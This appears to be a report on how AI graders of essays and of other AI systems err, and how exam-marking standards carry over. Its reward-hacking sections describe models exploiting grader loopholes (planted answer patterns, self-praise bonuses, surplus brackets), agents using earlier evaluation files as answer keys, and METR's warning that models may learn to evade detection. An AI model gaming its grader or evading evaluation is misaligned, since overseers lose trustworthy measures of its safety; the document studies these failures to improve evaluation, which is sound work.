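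### Why England requires a human marker

England's position is much closer to Australia's than to Texas's. Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications there, does not allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper by Joanna Williamson, attributes this to the regulator's rules, which require human judgement in marking, and to its concerns about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency.

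The requirement for human judgement differs from the other objections because better statistics can't satisfy it. They could answer a worry about inaccuracy, but the score would still come from a machine. An English exam board could not copy the Texas system even if its engine agreed perfectly with examiners, because the rules forbid using a machine as the primary marker.

Williamson also sets out a serious case for machines. They could make marking faster, cheaper and more consistent, and some candidates may consider them fairer. There are principled arguments for accepting them under the right conditions. But current evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI marking is valid for high-stakes qualifications, so an exam board would need evidence for its own subject, candidates and types of question. Agreement with human marks would not be enough. The research is more practical for a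 test that sets similar tasks every year, because the board can spread the cost over many candidates.

Ofqual encourages exam boards to explore AI in quality assurance, for example to find human marks that need checking. ETS had used e-rater on the GRE in much the same way. Under this arrangement, a person is still responsible for the mark.

If the rules ever changed and a machine marked first, a board would have to decide whether people should mark every answer again, mark only some again, or just watch the statistics. Marking everything again would give up most of the savings, but the Massachusetts errors show how much watching the statistics can miss. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires.

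Williamson also warns that using fewer human markers could lead to a loss of expertise, which would make machine scoring worse too. Texas employed thousands fewer scorers after it introduced its engine, but it still needs experienced ones to train and check the engine, read the answers that are difficult for it to score, and decide appeals.

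## How AI systems grade other AI systems, and their measured errors

AI systems produce far more text than people can read, so developers increasingly have other AI systems, mostly large language models, grade it. A school-test engine needs thousands of human-scored answers before it can score anything, but a language model can start grading as soon as someone writes instructions for it. Developers can therefore easily use a grader without finding out how accurate it is.

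### What a grader receives and returns

A grader usually receives the task, the output to grade and a rubric, and sometimes a reference answer. For example, it might get a patient's question, a chatbot's reply and the criterion "tells the patient when to see a doctor", and return "met" or "not met". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes grading one output at a time from comparing two or ranking several. The grader can return a score, a preference, a ranking or a verdict, often with an explanation. A sensible explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is sound, because it may not describe how the model reached that verdict.

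| Use | What the grader decides | What a wrong grade causes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Which model gives better answers | Buyers and researchers choose the worse model |
| Training | How much reward an answer earns | The model learns to produce whatever the grader overrates |
| Safety tests | Whether a model behaved dangerously | A false pass can lead to the release of a dangerous model; a false flag wastes work or delays a safe one |
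| Screening a deployed system | Whether to block a request or reply | Harmful material gets through, or a legitimate user is refused |

The same error can be harmless in one use and serious in another. A grader that takes ten points off every answer leaves a ranking unchanged, but it can fail a safe model on a test with a fixed pass mark. Random errors largely average out over the many answers behind a ranking, but each one can cause a wrong decision when the grader screens messages.

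### Severity in the Sunkavalli audit

The most detailed evidence on graders' severity comes from student essays, not AI output. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were English essays from the Hewlett competition. Each model scored every essay at least three times, except for one model that became unavailable before it could score the English essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the scores.

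The table shows how far each model's average score was from the human average. A negative number means the model was harsher.

| Grader | Portuguese essays: gap in points out of 1,000 | Portuguese essays: correlation with human scores | English essays: gap as % of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
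| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient and harshest models were 219 points apart, while all 12 correlations with human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Anyone who chose a grader by correlation would have picked Claude Opus 4.6, which was 147 points harsher than the human reference. That reference is uncertain because the human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify the raters. If those scores were too high, correcting them would change every gap in the first column but not the 219-point spread.

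The English essays have a better reference, since two trained people scored each one. The human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while the spread among the models was 15% to 33%. The models' severity didn't carry over from one language to the other. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient in Portuguese but harsher than Sonnet 4.6 in English. Rewording the English rubric changed the models' order of severity considerably, though rewording the Portuguese one hardly changed it.

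On two of the four English essay sets, every model's scores also fell further below the human scores as essay quality rose. On one set there was no such pattern, and on another it was reversed. Adding the same number of points to every score can't correct this kind of error.

### New versions and repeated scoring

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and severity changed in all five. On the 1,000-point scale, the newer model's average score differed by:

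- +125 points from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite;
- +45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5;
- −19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6;
- −71 points from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4;
- −133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next, its pupils' writing scores would fall sharply even if the writing had not changed. The school may not be able to keep using the old version. The provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so there are no English results for that model.

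Repeating the scoring made the results steadier but not much more accurate, because averaging one model's scores, however many there are, reduces only the random variation between them. On the Portuguese essays, that variation accounted for only about 19% of the variance in scores, excluding differences between the essays themselves. The other 81% or so came from differences between models, in overall severity and in how they treated particular topics and essays.

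The scores were less accurate than those of a second trained human on three of the four English essay sets. The figures below are typical errors, in points on each set's own scale.

| English essay set | Best model, average of three scores | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

### Calibration and the null results

After the pre-registered tests, Sunkavalli tried calibration, which estimates a grader's severity from a sample of human-scored essays and corrects for it. A simple correction based on 100 such essays cut the models' typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points to 160, and one based on ten essays cut it to 167.

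The error that remains after calibration would still matter to pupils. If the pass mark were 600 and the human scores were right, Nova Lite would have wrongly failed 56% of all pupils and wrongly passed 1% before calibration. Afterwards, it would have wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter would still have got the wrong result. Calibration can correct a grader's average score, but not its disagreements with humans about which essays are better.

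Two of the pre-registered hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli had expected that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with humans. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but even the largest swap could easily have arisen by chance. The test could have missed small effects, so it rules out only a large effect of severity on the ranking of graders.

The other failed hypothesis was that a new version could change severity while its agreement with humans stayed the same. In four of the five pairs, agreement changed too, so someone monitoring agreement might notice the switch. But checking severity directly is more sensitive and also shows how large a correction the scores need.

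A third result, on the halo effect, reversed under closer examination. Raters show this effect when their overall impression of an essay influences its marks for separate qualities, such as grammar and argument. The planned comparison suggested that the models had a slightly larger halo effect than trained humans, but it compared models on Portuguese essays with humans on English ones. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, no model had a larger effect than the worse of the two humans, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

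The audit has other limits. It used one company's platform and allowed only short replies, so the models could not write out their reasoning before scoring. The data also contained no information about pupils' backgrounds, which ruled out a fairness check.

### RAND's comparison of grading methods

Developers often try to improve a grader by making its instructions more elaborate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested whether this works. The researchers, at the American research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

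- Single rubric: the model receives the experts' rubric and gives a score.
- Rewritten rubric: a model first expands the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- List of items: the model checks each required element separately and adds up the results.
- Decomposition: a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, which the researchers weight.
- Optimised prompt: software searches for the instructions that work best on examples written by AI.

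The researchers tried these methods with Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each). Newer models have since overtaken all five. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale. They used either the list or decomposition on each kind of material, never both.

| Material | Single rubric | List or decomposition | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
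|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| AI answers about biology | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| AI replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Records of AI agents trying to order DNA | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or close to best on everything, and the elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the AI-written examples too closely. On the DNA task, four of the five models had exactly the same error with an optimised prompt, so these prompts may have made them give nearly every record the same score.

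The 9.8% average error on harmful requests doesn't show how dangerous the errors are. On the scale from 0 (a refusal) to 3, it amounts to about 0.3 points. The grader could have been one point off on 29% of replies, or completely wrong on about 10%, scoring harmful replies as refusals or the reverse. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know which of these happened, and how many of the errors were false passes.

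Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. On student essays, its error was about three percentage points lower than theirs. On the biology answers, the difference was not statistically significant. The model cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. Only three people graded each kind of material, so this is a pilot and doesn't prove that the model can replace them.

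### Graders that make the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) suggests that adding a second grader of a different kind may be a weak safeguard. The study compared two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. The decision models were Jev, from TypeSafe, and Decider, from Perplexity. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

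The table shows how often each grader matched the human label on six of the nine sets of material. The first two sets have yes-or-no criteria, and nearly all the criteria in the others have several levels. The last column shows how often one human rater matched the average of the others, where known.

| Material | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
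| Health advice from chatbots | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
| Essays by English learners | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| General replies from AI assistants | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| Replies in casual conversation | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

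The decision models often did as well as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. But some of these accuracies are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. On the assistant replies, a program that always gave the same score would be right 60% of the time. Only Decider beat it, and Decider's training data included human labels from that collection. On the long answers, a program that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer would be right 68.1% of the time.

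Newer models also graded essays by English learners more severely than people did. Human raters put 36% of their marks in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models each put at most about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have shared conventions that the written rubric left out. Decider did much better, but Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why.

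One test of whether different graders make the same mistakes used 84 cases in which Jev was wrong but very confident. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For Decider the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable opinions, because the human raters had often disagreed about them. Even so, agreement between two AI graders is poor evidence that either is right. Combining the graders' verdicts never clearly beat the best single grader. Sending the cheap grader's uncertain cases to a more expensive one saved money but added little accuracy.

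### Preference for a grader's own family

A grader may also favour answers from its own model family. This is hard to measure, because if the family is strong, the grader may prefer those answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by comparing different graders' verdicts on the same answers. The study used four families whose models anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 questions, graders from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts.

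All four families scored higher with their own grader. For example, Yi's answers got 49.7% of the available credit from the Yi grader but 42.1% from the other three. The advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7. A simpler calculation, which compares the scores a grader gives its own family with those it gives the others, would have made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased. It would have missed Yi's bias because Yi's answers were the weakest.

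Familiarity may partly explain the graders' preference for text from their own model family. They could predict that text much more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Something else could make an answer both predictable and appealing, so this doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

An advantage of 6.7 points could easily change a ranking. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten was 1.09 points. The two numbers measure slightly different things, so the comparison is only rough.

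Other studies suggest that the bias depends on the models and the task. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen grader was 2.8 points harder on its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that work with images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign of the bias.

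### Position and length

Position had a larger effect than family in Awuni and colleagues' study. When they swapped the order of two answers, the graders changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. If a grader picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, it contradicts itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%, so ordinary inconsistency can't explain rates this high. A grader that ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time would match Gemma's rate.

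Many, but not all, newer models do better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models released up to April 2026 and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half.

| Grader | Distance from one half |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
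| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent graders when it saw the same answers in the same order again, with a reliability of 0.992, but it was repeating the same mistake. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that graders favoured the first answer in all five languages tested, although this position bias was weaker in Hindi, Yoruba and Urdu than in English or Norwegian.

Studies disagree on whether AI graders favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the grader's choice, but they used only one set of instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers lengthened answers with filler. Gemini and Llama graders tended to prefer the longer version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. GPT-4o did favour longer answers on a different set of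 questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026). It chose the longer answer in 248 cases where people had preferred the shorter one, and the shorter answer in 171 cases where people had preferred the longer one. *PRIMEAPE* reports that GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B favoured long answers about 10 percentage points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. An owner therefore has to test the particular model on the particular task.

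### The critique and the strongest reply

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted AI graders before examining whether they were valid. They say adoption rested on the assumptions that language models can stand in for human judgement, evaluate competently, work at large scale and save money. Their strongest objection is that researchers tested the first assumption by correlating the models' scores with human scores of doubtful quality.

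The best example is a widely used collection of machine-written summaries, whose fluency people rated by comparing five summaries at a time on a five-point scale. Researchers who later validated AI graders against those ratings used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and sometimes gave the AI a different definition of fluency or none. A high correlation between the two sets of ratings therefore doesn't show that the AI and the people were judging the same thing.

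The critique is based on a selective reading of well-known papers, so it can't show how common such practices are. It also concedes that AI graders are generally cheaper than people. But the later measurements support its main point, because correlation did not reveal a 219-point difference in severity.

Defenders of AI graders can answer that human graders are inconsistent too, and that on a well-specified task an AI grader can agree with human graders about as well as they agree with each other. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with AI models on three short tasks, and GPT-5 scored the results with a detailed rubric. In a sample of those results, GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other. The study also shows that human opinion is an imperfect standard,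 because participants' impressions of a model depended partly on whether the researchers had described it as advanced or basic, while the quality of the work depended only on the model's real ability.

Rao and Callison-Burch's results also support the defenders. On four of the six sets with several human raters, the AI graders agreed with the human labels more, on average, than a single rater agreed with the others, as measured by weighted kappa. This comparison slightly favours the AI graders because the label they had to match averaged one more rating than the target for each human. The Hewlett competition's combined scores gave machines a similar advantage.

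AI graders do much better when the task is well specified. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 on questions with objectively correct answers. None of the 21 models exceeded 0.511 on people's preferences between chatbot replies, although the best ones chose the same winner as people about 85% of the time when people had a preference. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the 0.511 and the 85% to chance agreement, but part of it probably arises because the 85% leaves out ties.

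More detailed scales are harder as well. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 72B graded students' short science answers. It matched the human label 76% of the time (kappa 0.51) when choosing between correct and incorrect, but only 57% of the time (kappa 0.34) when choosing among five categories. Safety judgements can be hard to specify too. The best combination of graders in *CAREBench* reached a kappa of 0.55 with human annotators, which would be a weak basis for clearing a model without human review.

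Answers can become harder to grade as models improve, even when the question is clear. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI graders could tell if answers to mathematics problems were right. When the graders could read the explanation with each answer, they were correct about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the students in the study. The researchers then followed one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training and looked at wrong answers that the graders had accepted when they saw no explanation. Reading the model's explanations helped the graders catch 72% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences between answers, but only 60% afterwards, probably because the explanations for wrong answers had become more convincing.

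## Where the comparison with exam scoring holds and where it breaks

A language model that grades another model's answers does much the same job as a program that grades essays, so it seems reasonable to hold it to the same standards. That argument has three premises: a score supports a decision, a wrong score harms someone, and people can check the grader against a reference. If all three are true of an AI grader, anyone who relies on it needs the kinds of evidence that ETS and the nursing boards had to produce.

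### The premises

AI graders' scores clearly support decisions when a developer uses them to approve a model for release or to block a message. In training, each score changes the model slightly, although nobody looks at most of the scores. But a researcher who uses a grader to compare two versions of a summarising tool may make only decisions that can be reversed the next week, so the case for applying exam standards there is weak.

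A wrong exam score usually harms the candidate, while a wrong grade for a model mostly harms other people, such as patients who get dangerous advice from a medical chatbot that should have failed. Because wrongly passing a nurse can also harm patients, nurse licensing is a closer parallel than school tests, where most complaints are about undeserved fails.

How well the premise about a reference holds varies most from task to task. A program can check a sum better than any examiner, but people may disagree about whether a reply is helpful. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of research in which people judged machine-written text. The review found that researchers often defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all.

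The argument also depends on the candidate having little opportunity to study the grader, and on the two making different mistakes. Both assumptions are roughly true of students and examiners, but often false when one AI system grades another.

### Training a model against its grader

Students can learn what a scoring program rewards, and BABEL showed how much nonsense a program might accept. But a student gets few scored practice essays, while a model in training gets a score for every answer it writes. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the grader accepts a meaningless answer, the model may produce more like it without anyone having intended to cheat. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

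In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI grader as its only source of reward. The model wrote 76,800 answers in each run. Some graders accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer, so the researchers planted 14 such patterns in the model's earlier training data and watched which ones spread.

Multiplying how often the model produced a pattern by how often the grader accepted it predicted which pattern the model would exploit first. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time earns about one. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited its grader, the pattern with the highest product came first. The pattern that the grader accepted most often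 came first in only six of those runs, so testing the grader alone would have identified the wrong pattern in the other six.

Ordinary accuracy was an even worse guide to whether the model would exploit a grader. On hard problems, the model exploited a 97.9%-accurate grader in all three runs, but a related 93.3%-accurate grader in only one. It never exploited any grader on easy problems, probably because a trick gains little when honest answers usually earn the reward too. The model also exploited nothing in the control runs, which had no planted patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

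Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw in the grader instead, by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, training without a bonus raised their model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. When they trained another model to follow instructions, using the same bonus, its score on a test of that skill fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general test with an AI grader, stayed level, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the decline.

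*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a grading failure that arose without a planted flaw. The grader had the right answers to the mathematics problems, but the scores it gave rose sharply while the real accuracy of the model being trained peaked early. That model had started to add surplus brackets and HTML tags. The grader was a very small model, and a change to the training method largely prevented the problem.

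A comparison of two models also suggests, though it can't establish, that reinforcement training, which rewards a model for high-scoring behaviour, encourages exploits more generally. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites the comparison, which apparently comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement training, had a rate of 13.9%.

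Exploits can make the final score almost meaningless. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, but more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's July 2026 report on the test. METR (2026) also warned that much better behaviour from future models could be a bad sign, because they might have learned to evade detection. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the main aim of agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be to learn how its scoring worked.

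### Shared errors

Developers train language models on much the same text with similar methods, so the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Even unrelated models would probably agree more than 33% of the time, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

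A grader that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found that, as a result, graders overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its grader passes all the right answers. If the grader also passes a random 10% of the wrong answers, it will put the model's accuracy at 91%, close to the true 90%. But if the grader shares half of the model's mistakes, it will pass 50 wrong answers and put the accuracy at 95%. Testing the grader on another model's answers might not reveal this overestimate.

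Using a grader from another company helps less than one might hope. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine graders judge answers from 39 models. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama did better than the smaller Qwen on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy.

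A panel of graders has the same weakness when its members tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. If the errors of *k* graders have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

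Kohli's study used the majority answer of 100 people as the reference, so some verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible. By the same formula, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six votes. This comparison favors the people, because any mistake most of them shared became the reference answer.

More expensive models don't seem to remove the correlation between models' errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that it persisted when they switched to each vendor's higher tier. Checking models' answers for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human labels. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, two models that are consistently wrong in the same way produce no contradiction.

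### When experts can't supply the reference score

An essay rater can read the whole essay, but even experts may struggle to check an AI system's work. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians invited AI companies to attempt ten unpublished research problems in a project called First Proof. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that experts still disagreed about one proof from Google DeepMind.

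*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for AI graders that researchers built from some of the human referee reports in First Proof's second round. The test has only 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. At 95% confidence, a grader that rejected all 13 could still have an actual false-pass rate of up to 21%, and one that accepted all three correct proofs could have a false-flag rate of up to 63%.

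Experts also miss errors in material they can follow. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI grader's verdicts on teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of the verdicts wrong. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct verdicts. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong, experts would catch 22 of the wrong verdicts and object to 95 correct ones.

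*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a more worrying case, in which AI systems help to judge whether the next AI system is safe. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Most sciences correct such mistakes through later experiments, but here the correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it concerns systems more capable than today's. It still shows a limit of human reference scores, because a grader could match the reviewers perfectly and share all their oversights.

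AI can sometimes improve the reference, because confirming an error is easier than finding it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes 11 AI-written preprints that had passed OpenAI's internal review. OSVerify, a checking program from Liu's group, found a mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived. OSVerify also found an error in another proof after 12 rounds of checks by other AI systems had found none. Liu has an interest in showing the program at its best, and finding errors doesn't prove that none remain.

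Statistics also cannot replace experts entirely. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, any method of correcting the grader's bias can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

### Leaked tests and missing complaints

The memorised GRE questions could help only candidates who obtained them. If a test leaks into a model's training data, every copy of the model benefits. Leaks can also affect the grader. Chehbouni and colleagues note that developers mostly validate graders on public collections, which the graders may have seen in training.

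Agents can also find answers during a test. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents used files of earlier evaluation results as an answer key. The same project shows the danger of reusing a small validation set. After developers adjusted a grader on 15 folders, it matched human labels 80% of the time on those folders, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 software projects.

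In Massachusetts, a teacher noticed that a competent essay had received a zero. A developer may likewise challenge a grader that fails a good model, but has little reason to question an undeserved pass. People harmed by a model that should have failed never see its grade, so the most dangerous errors may go unreported.

### What is easier to check

Some checks cost much less with AI graders than with human raters. A person who rereads an essay may remember the first score, while a model can regrade the same answer hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini changed 8% of its verdicts when its settings allowed random variation.

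Every AI grader can also score every answer, an arrangement called a fully crossed design. In a large essay programme each rater reads only a small share, so a harsh rater can be hard to tell from one who received weak essays. Kohli's nine graders all judged the same 1,000 items, so differences between their averages had to come from the graders.

Developers can also plant answers of known quality. *CLExEval* (2026) collected 142 medical answers that experts had judged to be failures, then counted how many of them four AI graders passed. Planting bad answers in a live school test would be harder, because human raters might recognise them and the scoring schedule leaves little time for extra work.

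The biggest advantage is that a program can verify some answers. Lyu and colleagues used a simple program to compare final answers with the correct numbers. It matched a human check on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct but in the wrong format. Proof checkers can verify proofs far too long for a person to read. According to Liu, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

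A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Liu reports a dispute of this kind over an OpenAI result on the equations of fluid flow. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore recommends human reconstruction and independent use of the results alongside formal checking. It reviews assessments of ten AI-generated results and finds no unresolved confirmed error in a main result, though some assessments were less thorough than others.

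### The case for lighter requirements

Much AI grading serves research in which a mistake does little harm. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) compares ways of answering questions about meeting transcripts. It justifies its AI grader with an earlier finding that GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time. It also uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2, because another study found that scores on a ten-point scale formed only three distinct groups. This much evidence seems proportionate for choosing a search method.

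Heavy requirements could also prevent useful tests. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that human grading is too slow and expensive for evaluations that run continuously during training. *EuroExec* (2026) used experts to grade AI answers to executives' decision problems and considers human evaluation the best method for such tasks. But it concedes that another panel would give different numbers, and that adding new models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. A rough test is often better than none, and some models would go untested if every test needed a new expert panel.

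An imperfect grader can give a good estimate of the share of a model's answers that are good if the grader's error rates are known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops this approach. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it passes 65% of a model's answers, about 60% are actually good, since 0.95 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% is 65%. The correction doesn't identify which answers are bad, and it fails if training leads the model to produce the kind of bad answer that the grader passes.

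These are good reasons to require little evidence for a grader that only helps researchers choose what to try next. They don't justify later using the same grader to train a model or approve its release without new evidence.

### Which demands carry over

| Demand in exam scoring | For a high-stakes AI grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State the decision and the harm an error could do | Unchanged | The same grader may suit research but not a release decision |
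| Measure severity as well as agreement | Unchanged | A grader can rank answers well and still be too harsh or lenient |
| Recheck scores after a change of version | Unchanged | A new version can shift every score |
| Invite people to try to fool the grader | Stronger | Training can find flaws that people missed, so one test beforehand isn't enough |
| Compare errors between groups | Stronger | Errors can depend on which model wrote the answer and how closely it resembles the grader |
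| Use a second rater | Stronger | Another language model may make the same mistake, so the second check should come from a person or a program |
| Keep test material secret | Stronger | One leak can affect every copy of a model |
| Look for errors besides those people report | Stronger | Nobody is likely to report an undeserved pass |
| Match human scores | Not needed where a program can fully verify the answer | The program is the better reference |
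| Let candidates appeal, and limit stress and test length | Doesn't apply to the model | These protections exist for human candidates |

Despite the difference in the last row, AI graders of AI systems still need to be fair to people. If a grader marks down replies in non-standard English, training on its scores may produce a chatbot that serves some users worse than others, and those users had no part in the test.

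## A validation procedure for an AI grader

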